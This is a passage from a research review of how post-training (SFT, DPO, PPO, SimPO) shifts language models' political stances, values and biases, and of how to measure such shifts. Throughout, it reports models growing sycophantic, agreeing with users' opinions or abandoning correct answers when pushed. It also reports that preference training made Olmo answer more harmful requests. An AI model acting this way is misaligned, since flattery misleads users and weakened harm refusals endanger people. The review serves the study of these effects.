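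By contrast, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from training before the preference stage. They tested three families of open models on three benchmarks. One benchmark describes a user's view on politics, philosophy or language research and measures how often the model agrees with it. After SFT, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training.

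| Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Yang and colleagues also found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO on all three benchmarks, though only by 2 to 4 points. Their factual test used up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, and the SFT model already gave in about 60% of the time, which may have left less room for DPO to increase the rate. Both studies found that Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced sycophancy on factual questions. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's judged pairs with delta-learning pairs, sycophancy more than doubled from the SFT level.

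On the opinion questions, Olmo 3's largest increase came after DPO, during the final reinforcement learning stage. A stage with almost no political data can therefore change how a model responds to political views. But agreeing with the user is different from favouring one political side. A sycophantic model might support immigration when a liberal asks and oppose it when a conservative does, and a test that leaves out the user's views would not detect this.

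## Measuring a chat model's judgements against its base model

Tests of factual sycophancy check whether a model keeps or abandons a correct answer. On a contested question, researchers can measure only the model's stated judgement, and base and chat models respond very differently. A base model may not answer at all, and a chat model may decline or hedge. The choice of test can therefore make the two models' judgements seem to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference.

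### When a model gives no usable answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gave three base models multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion-poll questions. They counted the option number with the highest probability as the model's answer. The models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, regardless of its content. Whether such a model seems to support or oppose a view therefore depends on whether "agree" or "disagree" is listed first. Liu and colleagues concluded that these outputs did not reflect values and left the base models out of their analysis.

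The experiments began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which taught the models to reply with an option number. In most experiments, the SFT data represented the opinions of two groups equally, and most of the resulting checkpoints favoured neither group strongly. These checkpoints are a clean baseline for later training stages, but they no longer measure the base model's judgements.

Chat models, by contrast, sometimes refuse to answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 opinion questions to six chat models in *My Answer is C*. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused to answer about half of them, while the 70-billion-parameter version refused fewer than one in ten. Those models date from 2023, and refusal rates vary widely between developers and versions.

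Counting refusals differently can reverse a result, as leaving out neutral answers did for Qwen's agreement score. Suppose a base model agrees with a statement in 55 of 100 answers and disagrees in 45, while the chat model agrees in 41, disagrees in 9 and declines in 50. Agreement has fallen from 55% to 41% of all answers, but it has risen from 55% to 82% of the answers that take a side. The first comparison shows how often users will read an answer that agrees, and the second shows which way the model leans when it takes a side. Readers can make either comparison if a study reports the shares of agreement, disagreement and refusal.

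Liu and colleagues faced a similar choice with answers that matched neither group's majority view. On questions outside the training data, these made up between 7.7% and 18.9% of answers on average. Their main conclusions were the same whether their scores included these answers or not.

### Answer-token probabilities

The method that takes the least compute is to end a multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on as the next token. Researchers often use it for base models because it works even if the model would not have written any of these letters.

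First-token probabilities are a less suitable measure of a chat model's answer, because the model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal instead of an option letter. Wang and colleagues compared each model's most probable option letter with the answer it actually wrote. The two differed on 66.2% of opinion questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained only part of the mismatch. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more accurate than first-token answers on a knowledge test and depended less on the position of the options.

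*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) measured how the order and labels of answer options affected 43 models' responses to 25 questions from an American census survey. The models tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "A". After averaging over different orders of the options, base models' probabilities were spread almost evenly across the answers, whatever the question. Chat models' answers varied more from question to question, but even for GPT-4, they were closer to the census results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

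These even splits can also make a model seem to resemble a particular group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that in opinion surveys, too, models appeared closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly divided. They suggest that an earlier finding, that preference training moves models towards liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, could be an artefact of the test.

Researchers sometimes include an example question and answer in the prompt to show the model what format to use, but the example can bias the result. When Wang and colleagues used an example that ended in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B-Chat's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time. When they gave no example and instead told the model to start its answer with a letter, it was C 32% of the time.

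### Forced choice and side-by-side comparison

In a forced-choice test, the model must choose from a fixed set of answers, often without a neutral option. This gets an answer from a chat model that would otherwise hedge, but it may also produce a preference that would rarely appear in ordinary use.

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (June 2026), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues tested how much the form of a question matters. They asked 19 models questions about gender, race and religion in two ways. In one version, the model considered each person or group separately, as in "Should the school hire Mary?" In the other, it had to choose between two, such as Mary and James. The prompts did not contain enough information to justify either choice. They generated 25 answers to each prompt and swapped the order of the options.

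On a test about giving someone an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B treated women and men almost identically when it considered them separately. When it had to choose between a woman and a man, it picked the woman about 62% of the time if it answered immediately and almost 90% of the time if it first reasoned step by step. Most of the other models also showed larger preferences in direct comparisons, especially with reasoning, although some preferences stayed small. Reasoning also made the results more stable across 54 versions of the prompt, so a preference that stays stable when the prompt is reworded may still depend on the form of the test.

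The preference persisted even with a neutral option. Llama 3.1 70B chose "Prefer not to answer" 92% of the time on the same test, but its other answers favoured women by about two to one. Models also sometimes described their choices as random. When Llama did, it picked the same sex before and after the swap about 90% of the time, whereas random choices would have matched half the time.

Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend direct comparisons to uncover hidden bias. But if only the chat model can reason step by step, or if the chat model gets comparisons while the base model gets single questions, differences between their answers could come from the test rather than from training. Their experiments concern stereotypes and discrimination, not policy, so they are better evidence about test design than about political stances.

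Reasoning does not always enlarge a preference. Liu and colleagues trained models on data containing different mixtures of two groups' opinions. Models that answered directly exaggerated the majority opinion, while those that reasoned first stayed close to the actual mixture. This result is compatible with that of Marcuzzi and colleagues, who tested existing chat models on choices between people, because Liu and colleagues trained their models on survey questions. Researchers can't assume that reasoning shifts answers in a known direction, so they need to use the same reasoning instructions at every checkpoint.

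### Free text and a judge model

Letting the model write freely comes closest to ordinary use. Bhatia and colleagues asked 550 questions across 11 topics and sampled five answers to each, with a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 256 tokens. For base models, they added "Response:" after the question to encourage an answer. GPT-4o then classified the stance of each answer. The researchers define drift magnitude as the change in each stance's average share between two checkpoints.

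Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92%, so the true agreement rate is plausibly between 85% and 96%. The overall error rate is less of a risk than errors that affect one model more than the other. GPT-4o may classify a chat model's tidy answer correctly but misread a base model's rambling one as neutral, or as supportive because it repeats the question. The chat model would then seem to have changed its stance when it had only become easier to classify. Checking a separate sample from each checkpoint would reveal such uneven errors.

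The results also depend on how accurately the judge classifies answers. In Wang and colleagues' study, simple text matching identified the chosen option correctly 55% of the time. A small Mistral model was correct 35% of the time without examples, but 99% after training on about 1,000 labelled answers. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used Llama 3 as a judge and compared its classifications with those of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. The median agreement was 0.7, where 1 is perfect. AI judges may agree because they share a bias, so even high agreement between them cannot replace human checks.

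### The implicit reward

Researchers can also measure a shift without asking the model to answer anything, by calculating the gap between the implicit rewards of two texts, a and b. This gap is the quantity u in the DPO loss. If it is positive, training raised the probability of a relative to b. The gap measures the change from the reference model, not the final stance, so a model can have a positive gap in favour of immigration and still be far more likely to oppose it.

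Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, used this method to study bias against transgender and nonbinary people. They examined base, SFT and DPO versions of Pythia and Llama models in four sizes. All the DPO models had β = 0.1 and had trained on the same three preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. The measurement had four steps:

1. Take a stigmatising sentence, such as one claiming that transgender people are unfit for professional work, and remove the name of the group.
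2. Make one version about a transgender or nonbinary identity and another about a binary one.
3. Present the two sentences as possible answers to a question about which group is more likely to fit the claim.
4. Calculate log( π / π_ref ) for each sentence and record which is higher.

The researchers did this for 15,600 pairs. If DPO had affected both groups alike, it would have favoured the sentence about transgender or nonbinary people in about half of them.

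They also tested the models' writing by having them continue sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid" and using a classifier to measure how often the continuations were negative. The text gap in the table is the percentage of negative continuations for transgender and nonbinary identities minus the percentage for binary ones.

| Model | Pairs in which DPO favoured stigma against transgender or nonbinary people | Text gap after SFT | Text gap after SFT and DPO |
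|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 50.7% | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 61.0% | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 77.7% | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 91.5% | 12.3 | 13.1 |

The two measures agree for Pythia 2.8B, where DPO had almost no effect on either. They disagree for Llama 13B, which has by far the highest figure in the first column but a rise of less than one point in the text gap. One likely reason is that the first column counts how often DPO favoured a sentence, so a tiny increase in probability counts as much as a huge one. The tests also used different sentences.

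The selection rate was 74.4% when DPO started from the base version of Llama 13B and 91.5% when it started from the SFT version. Each rate measures change from a different reference model, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much bias SFT added.

Christian and colleagues point out that any two models define an implicit reward, even if neither was trained from the other by DPO. A researcher can therefore use the method to compare a base model with its final chat model. But raw log-ratios exaggerate changes in very unlikely words. If a word's probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, it scores as highly as one that rises from 0.05% to 50%, though no user would ever notice the first change. For tokens with probability p in one model and q in the other, Christian and colleagues use

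score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p),

which gives little weight to tokens that neither model is likely to produce. They tested it by training a Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority. This score was better at recovering those words than the other measures they tried. It can still pick up differences in style. In a comparison of Gemma with Llama, the token with the strongest shift towards Gemma was the symbol for bold text, just ahead of "Love".

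The implicit reward can also depend on exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and ordinary reward models on the same UltraFeedback data. The implicit ones were usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. Training that raises the implicit reward of one answer may not change the reward of a paraphrase, or may even lower it. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found implicit reward models consistently less accurate than ordinary ones. Researchers therefore need to test many wordings of each position in the immigration debate, because one sentence per side is a poor test.

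A high implicit reward for an answer doesn't mean the model will produce it, either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It ranked valid routes above invalid ones 99.3% of the time but could not generate any. A model might similarly rank pro-immigration answers higher than its reference model does and still never write one.

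### Controls for a fair comparison

Rewording questions shows whether a model's answers depend on the topic or only on the phrasing. *Beyond prompt brittleness* (2024) tested four models on 50 policy statements. The models' answers to a statement and its paraphrases agreed moderately well, with scores between 0.52 and 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For negated statements, the scores were between −0.10 and −0.36, so a model's answer to a statement poorly predicted its answer to the negation. If a model agrees both that immigration should rise and that it should not, it probably tends to agree with statements regardless of their content.

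Small changes in wording can affect answers as much as negation does. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that switching between "allow" and "forbid", or reversing the order of the options, strongly affected Llama-2-7B's answers. A test should therefore average over both orders and several wordings, and use the same set at every checkpoint.

The prompt format is hard to keep constant because chat models are trained with markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and base models generally aren't. Giving both models plain text means testing the chat model in a format unlike its chat training, while giving each its usual format means that both the model and the format differ. Researchers can test the chat model in both formats to see whether its stance changes. If it does, the difference from the base model may be partly due to format.

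Repeated sampling shows whether an answer is typical. *Beyond prompt brittleness* used 30 samples per prompt and counted a stance only if it was statistically significant. More samples reduce random error but do not remove the bias a question introduces.

Results from one family of models may not apply to another. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on conflicts between personal preferences and cultural norms. Tuning shifted Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards personal preferences, but shifted DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. An average over all four families could hide these opposite shifts.

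### Dividing a shift between SFT and DPO

Suppose that researchers apply these controls and measure how often a model agrees with one statement at three checkpoints. The figures are invented.

| Checkpoint | Agreement | Log-odds of agreement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 0.20 | – |
| After SFT | 65% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| After DPO | 82% | 1.52 | 0.90 |

The log-odds are log( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the share of answers that agree. DPO accounts for 0.90 of the total shift of 1.32, or about 68%. In percentage points, its share would be 17 out of 27, or 63%. Log-odds are more useful here because DPO's ideal solution multiplies the odds of an answer, which adds a fixed amount to its log-odds. A shift of 0.90 raises agreement by 17 points in a model that starts at 65%, but by only 3 points in one that starts at 95%.

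If training reached the ideal solution, even a slight preference among labellers could produce this shift when β is small. The required difference in reward is 0.90β. At β = 0.1 this is 0.09, and σ(0.09) is 0.522, so a preference of about 52:48 for the agreeing answer would be enough. At β = 1, the same shift would require a preference of about 71:29.

Sampling error can make such a division very uncertain. With 100 independent answers at each checkpoint, the 95% margin of error on the DPO step is about 0.66, so the true shift could be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.56. With 1,000 answers, the margin falls to about 0.21. The margins are wider when the answers come from only a few prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

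### Direction and consistency

A rise in agreement from 55% to 82% could mean that training created a strong stance, or that the base model already had the stance and training only made its answers consistent. Here are two invented base models that both agree with the statement 55% of the time on average.

| Model | Agreement when "agree" comes first | Agreement when "agree" comes second | Average agreement | Average log-odds |
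|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive base model | 99.4% | 11.1% | 55% | 1.52 |
| Evenly divided base model | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Either model after SFT and DPO | 82% | 82% | 82% | 1.52 |

The order of the options has a large effect on the first base model. If L₁ and L₂ are its log-odds of agreeing in the two orders, then

lean = ½ (L₁ + L₂) and order effect = ½ (L₁ − L₂).

Before training, the first model had a lean of 1.52 and an order effect of 3.6. Training removed the order effect but left the lean unchanged. The second model had no order effect, and training raised its lean from 0.20 to 1.52. Averaging the log-odds distinguishes these two cases, which look identical if the percentages are averaged instead.

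Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged probabilities, so some of the base models they found nearly even could have had a hidden lean of this kind. The calculation assumes that order shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the model's lean, which may not be exactly true. When agreement is close to 0% or 100%, it also needs token probabilities or many samples, because the estimated log-odds are infinite if, for example, a model never agrees in 20 attempts.

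Moore and colleagues' results suggest that chat training can make a model's answers less consistent. They measured how much answers varied across questions on the same topic, using a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence in which higher numbers mean less consistency and the maximum is about 0.46. The average was 0.19 for the chat version of Llama 3 and 0.12 for the base version. The chat model was very consistent on women's rights but scored about 0.4 on euthanasia, compared with about 0.2 for the base model. Most other chat models they tested were also less consistent than their base versions, both within topics and across paraphrases.

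This measure may explain part of the result, because it compares whole distributions of answers rather than majority answers. Suppose a base model supports euthanasia 55% of the time on one question and 45% on another. The ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence between those answers is only 0.007, although the majority answer has changed. A chat model that supports it 95% and 60% of the time scores 0.14, about 20 times as much, although its majority answer stays the same. A base model can therefore seem consistent because its answers are always close to evenly split. This may not explain the whole result, since Moore and colleagues found no order bias in their larger models, and some of those may have had steady leanings before chat training.

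Researchers can separate changes in the direction of a model's judgements from changes in their consistency by averaging each question's log-odds over the same wordings and option orders at every checkpoint, and reporting the spread across those variants separately. If training only made existing stances more consistent, the base model's average lean on each question should predict which side the chat model takes. If the chat model often takes the opposite side, training has changed the direction of its judgements.

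Researchers can get stronger evidence about DPO itself by training two copies of the same SFT model, one on the original preference pairs and one with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy. If the labels created the stance, the two copies should move in opposite directions. If both instead take the SFT model's stance more often, DPO has made an existing stance more consistent.

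## Which training stage moves a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues ran a swapped-label experiment of this kind and also measured stances at many points during SFT and preference training. They concluded that SFT establishes most of a model's stances and that preference training on popular datasets rarely changes them. Other researchers have found large changes at the DPO stage, and some have found little change after pretraining. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each group trained on and measured.

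### Stances after supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues drew their test questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 subjects on which people's values clearly differ, and filtered out factual ones. In symbols, the drift magnitude for a stance s on a topic T is

M_s = v_after(T)_s − v_before(T)_s,

where "before" and "after" refer to the start and end of a training stage. A drift of +0.10 for support means that support rose by 10 percentage points.

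The researchers started from base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion) and compared two public SFT datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists mostly of practical tasks, which an older OpenAI model generated and answered, starting from 175 human-written examples.

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share by 0.38. Training on Alpaca left that share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15. Both results match the training data. Among the WildChat conversations that resembled the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the comparable Alpaca examples supported the topic. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals rather than balanced answers.

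Preference training may still have contributed to these stances. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 on human preferences before WildChat's users talked to it, and its refusals then became training examples for Llama. A stance that a model acquires during SFT can therefore come from another model's preference training.

Part of the measured effect of SFT may also come from models learning to answer at all rather than changing their stance, because base models often fail to answer the question. The timing fits this explanation, since the neutral share came close to its peak after only 9% of the WildChat run. However, that 9% is about 69,000 examples, which is enough to teach a model opinions as well as a format.

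### Ordinary preference pairs

For the next stage, Bhatia and colleagues trained the SFT models on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or the same number from HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO and with SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which has no reference model. The SimPO loss is

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( β · log π_θ(y_c|x) / |y_c| − β · log π_θ(y_r|x) / |y_r| − γ ) ],

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin between the chosen and rejected answers. Dividing by length stops longer answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens.

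The table gives the drifts after training on UltraFeedback in percentage points, in the order support / neutral / oppose.

| Topic | DPO | PPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +7 / −13 / +6 | +5 / −5 / +1 | +11 / −10 / 0 |
| Immigration | +2 / −12 / +10 | +11 / −10 / 0 | +18 / −17 / −1 |
| Climate action | +1 / −10 / +10 | +20 / −18 / −1 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which is fair for some of them, but SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points. DPO also reduced neutral answers on immigration by 12 points, nearly a third of the rise that WildChat had caused. Chance may account for part of this fall, as each topic has only 50 questions. If the change varied between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points.

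The direction of the changes is harder to explain than their size. On immigration and climate action, PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO turned them into opposing ones. All three methods used the same preference data, UltraFeedback, so a leaning in that data can't explain the difference by itself. Likelihood displacement might explain it, but the experiment did not test for it.

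### Pairs built to differ in stance

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the limited change was due to the pairs and not the algorithms. They measured the value gap of a pair as the distance between the stance probabilities of its two answers,

g = √( Σ_s [ p_c(s) − p_r(s) ]² ),

where p_c(s) and p_r(s) are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected answers take stance s. The gap is 0 when the two answers have the same stance probabilities and 1.41 when one fully supports a topic and the other fully opposes it. Most of the relevant pairs in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF had a very small gap. Their answers often differed only in style or tone.

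The researchers then built a dataset with much larger gaps. They selected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. They made one version with the supporting answers labelled as chosen and another with the labels swapped. The table shows how much DPO raised the favoured stance in two models trained with SFT on WildChat.

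| Topic | Llama 3B, labels favour support | Llama 3B, labels favour opposition | Qwen 4B, labels favour support | Qwen 4B, labels favour opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.16 |
| Abortion | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.62 |
| Climate action | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| Progressive economic and social policy | +0.77 | +0.63 | +0.75 | +0.23 |
| Death penalty | +0.30 | +0.81 | +0.16 | +0.50 |

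The 0.46 for immigration is a rise in opposition, according to the paper's appendix, although the main text gives it as a rise in support. Support fell by 0.06. When the labels were swapped, support rose by 0.53. Two copies of one SFT model, trained on the same answers, therefore moved in opposite directions, which is strong evidence that DPO can create a stance as well as make an existing one more consistent.

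The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the value gap, because every prompt in the new dataset concerned one of the tested topics, whereas such prompts are a small part of UltraFeedback's general mixture. A dataset with equally large gaps but few relevant prompts might have much less effect. Training length doesn't explain the difference, since the runs on ordinary data used more than six times as many pairs for the same number of passes.

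Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strongly amplifies stances the SFT model already takes but only partly instils those it rarely takes. This describes Qwen better than Llama. Llama's opposition to abortion rose by 90 percentage points, so it must have started at 10% or less and ended at 90% or more.

One proposed explanation for the pattern is that answers the SFT model already considers probable give a stronger training signal. But the DPO loss gives every pair the same weight at the first step, whatever the SFT model's leaning. A simpler explanation is that DPO starts from the SFT model's odds. If training adds 3 to the log-odds of a stance, a stance the model took 40% of the time rises to 93%, but one it took 2% of the time rises to only 29%.

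Some topics are also hard to score. When the labels favoured answers that opposed racism, Llama's answers that GPT-4o classified as supporting "racism" rose by 0.18, slightly more than those it classified as opposing it. GPT-4o may have counted support for discussing or fighting racism as support for the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 93% of GPT-4o's classifications in a check of 25,000 answers, but both models can misclassify answers in the same way when a label is ambiguous.

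### The comparison between algorithms

When the preferred responses in these pairs were the ones supporting immigration, training raised Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 under DPO, 0.15 under SimPO and 0.00 under PPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that the algorithm affects how far a stance moves even when the data stay the same. They suggest that PPO's penalty for diverging from the SFT model keeps Llama's stance from shifting.

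However, DPO's learning rate was 0.00001, twenty times the 0.0000005 used for the other two methods. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so some of DPO's apparent strength could come from its larger steps. Because the three methods use different losses, even equal learning rates would not guarantee equally strong training. A fairer test would compare the models at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, or at the same accuracy on held-out pairs.

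PPO sometimes changed stances too. After SFT on Alpaca, PPO with labels favouring opposition to immigration cut support by 0.35 and raised opposition by 0.37. DPO's changes were smaller, at −0.18 and +0.26. The appendix lists identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen after Alpaca on every topic, which is almost certainly a copying error. We therefore can't tell which model these figures describe, but they count against a general rule that PPO preserves stances and DPO changes them.

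### An unexpected result for β

Bhatia and colleagues also varied β for the smaller Llama model on three topics. They report that a smaller β made stances drift less under DPO because it kept the model closer to the reference. The formula for DPO's ideal model predicts the reverse. For PPO they found that a weaker penalty allowed more drift, as expected.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at four values of β, from 2 down to 0.05. It follows the usual reading that a lower β means stronger pressure from the preference data, and reports 1/β as the strength of "preference pressure".

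A small β can also slow training, which might explain the unexpected result. But Bhatia and colleagues used the Adam optimiser for SFT and PPO, and if they also used it for DPO, it would cancel much of this effect.

Alternatively, the models with a small β may have moved further from the SFT model, but not towards support. The experiment tracked the share of supportive answers, not the distance from the SFT model. If DPO pushed probability towards vague or incoherent text, GPT-4o might have classified the answers as neutral, and the drift in support would look small. Measuring the KL divergence from the SFT model at each β would show whether the models barely changed or changed in another way. Without that measurement, the result is not a good reason to lower β to protect a model's stances.

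### What the value gap leaves out

The value gap measures how far apart the stances in a pair of answers are, but not which stance is preferred. If every pair in a dataset contains one answer for immigration and one against, and each side is preferred half the time, the average gap is the maximum, 1.41, but the labels give the model no overall reason to change sides. If only a tenth of the pairs contain opposing stances, the average gap is 0.14, even if the supportive answer is preferred in every one of those pairs.

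DPO could therefore have a larger effect on stance with the second dataset. The formatting experiment with delta learning showed that a small but consistent difference can have a large effect. An audit should report how often each stance is preferred in pairs that contain both, along with the average gap. Bhatia and colleagues' synthetic pairs had large, consistent gaps, which is the easiest case for DPO.

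The position of the model's own answers matters too, as a study of Olmo 3 found.

### Values and refusals in Olmo 3

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model after each training stage. They used 43,960 queries, each implicitly setting two values from a list of 265 against each other. A judge model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the scores into a ranking.

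The ranking changed most during SFT and DPO and much less during the final reinforcement learning. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO. By contrast, DPO was not a main source of change in Bhatia and colleagues' results with ordinary preference data.

Most of the change during DPO, however, came from the model refusing less often. For some of the 265 values, the answer that expresses the value most strongly is a refusal. For example, a model might show respect for intellectual property by declining to reproduce a book. If it becomes more willing to help with requests in general, its score for that value falls, even if its answers to direct questions about copyright stay the same. In a version of the test that avoided refusals, safety-related values still tended to move together, though less closely, so refusal may not explain everything.

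The fall in neutral answers that Bhatia and colleagues measured could have a similar cause. Their WildChat-trained models had learned from data in which most neutral examples were refusals. If UltraFeedback's labels favour answers that engage with the question, DPO would reduce refusals, and the models would take a side more often without necessarily changing which side they take.

Sun and colleagues also predicted much of the change from the preference data alone. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, and measured how closely the average difference aligned with a direction representing each value. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 means identical rankings. The method may mainly have detected the fall in refusals, which affected many values at once.

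In one case, comparing the chosen and rejected answers gave the wrong prediction. The researchers ran DPO on Olmo 3 with HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, and the model became less safe even though the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones. The chosen answers were still much less safe than those Olmo 3 would have written. Similarly, DPO could make a politically balanced model more partisan if the rejected answers were strongly partisan and the chosen ones only slightly less so, because it could raise the probability of the chosen answers.

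The model's starting point also affected how far it moved. Training on 16,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs changed the model's values more when the chosen and rejected answers were swapped. The swapped pairs pushed the model towards refusal, as SFT already had.

Ai2, which developed Olmo, describes related work with the interpretability company Goodfire that traced such changes to individual preference pairs. The work found that preference training had made Olmo more willing not only to answer harmful requests but also to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, an effect that researchers would be unlikely to test for.

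### A preference that appeared at DPO

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found a change in larger Olmo models that refusals can't explain. In its test, a user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, one harmless and one harmful. The text stops just before the user reports the result, and the model predicts the next word. The coin is fair, so a model with no preference should give heads and tails equal probability, whichever task each one stands for.

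Nguyen combined 10 harmless tasks with 10 harmful ones and presented each combination in four arrangements. These cancel out any tendency to favour the word "heads" or the task that comes first. The bias is the average of

P(harmless outcome) − P(harmful outcome)

over the 400 items. A bias of 0.2, for example, means that the model gives the harmless outcome a probability of 60%.

In Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed flat from the base model through SFT, then rose sharply at DPO. Reinforcement learning left it unchanged with plain-text prompts and increased it further with chat-formatted prompts. In Olmo 3 32B Think, a reasoning model that also went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, the bias stayed near the base model's value at every stage.

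Nguyen attributes the difference between the two models to the kinds of preference pairs they learned from. The Instruct pairs rank chat answers, so they reward particular ways of behaving as an assistant. The Think pairs contrast a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's on reasoning tasks. This explanation agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the content of the pairs matters more than the use of DPO itself. But the two models also differ in version and SFT data, so the comparison can't show that the preference pairs alone caused the difference. Training each SFT model separately on each set of pairs would be a better test.

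Training other than DPO can also move this preference. Nguyen also tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice in a single field. The bias was +0.08 in the original model, −0.14 after training on advice about extreme sports and −0.17 after training on financial advice.

DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's safety-related values but gave the 32-billion-parameter model a preference for harmless tasks. The tests measure different things, so these results do not necessarily conflict. A model could answer more harmful requests and still predict that a user is more likely to make a harmless one. Few informed people would defend the harmful tasks, so neither test involves a contested question in the usual sense. The results therefore show only that DPO can change a model's preferences.

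### Studies that found little change after pretraining

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints and concluded that social bias emerges early in pretraining and then stays fairly stable. One of its tests, CrowS-Pairs, contains 1,677 pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one that reverses the stereotype. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. The table tracks OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, through training.

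| Checkpoint | Stereotyped sentence more probable |
|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% |
| After 10,000 of 1.9 million pretraining steps | 54.9% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| End of the follow-up phase | 59.8% |
| After SFT | 59.1% |
| After DPO | 59.9% |
| Final model | 59.7% |

DPO changed the score by 0.8 percentage points, a net difference of 14 sentence pairs. For comparison, the scores of ten small models that differed only in their random seed spanned 3.9 points.

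Yahia and colleagues also examined activations inside three families of models. They disrupted the part of a sentence that names a group, which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, and then restored the preference by copying in activations from an undisturbed run. Activations from the base model worked about as well in the chat model as the chat model's own, and the chat model's activations worked about as well in the base model. Later training therefore seems to have left the underlying associations largely intact.

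This is good evidence about stereotyped associations but weak evidence about stated judgements, because none of the sentences answers a question. A chat model may assign a higher probability to "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" than to the same sentence with "diligent", yet reject the claim when a user asks about it. The researchers also tried a test that requires answers, but the smaller models tended strongly to choose particular answer letters whatever the question. Their bias scores were close to zero, but this is weak evidence about their views.

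Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, compared hidden and open racial bias. To measure hidden bias, they gave Llama 3 8B matching social media posts in African American English and Standard American English and asked it to complete a description of the writer. For each personality trait t, the association score is the average of

log( p(t | African American English) / p(t | Standard American English) ).

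A positive score means the model links the trait more closely with African American English. The test for open bias uses explicit racial labels such as "Black" and "White" instead of the posts.

The base model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English and neutral traits with Standard American English. This pattern remained after DPO and two other preference methods. DPO on HH-RLHF raised the hidden association scores fairly evenly, by an average of 0.175, so the differences between traits remained. Open bias changed more easily, and DPO lowered its scores by an average of 0.365, which cuts the ratio of the two probabilities by about 31%.

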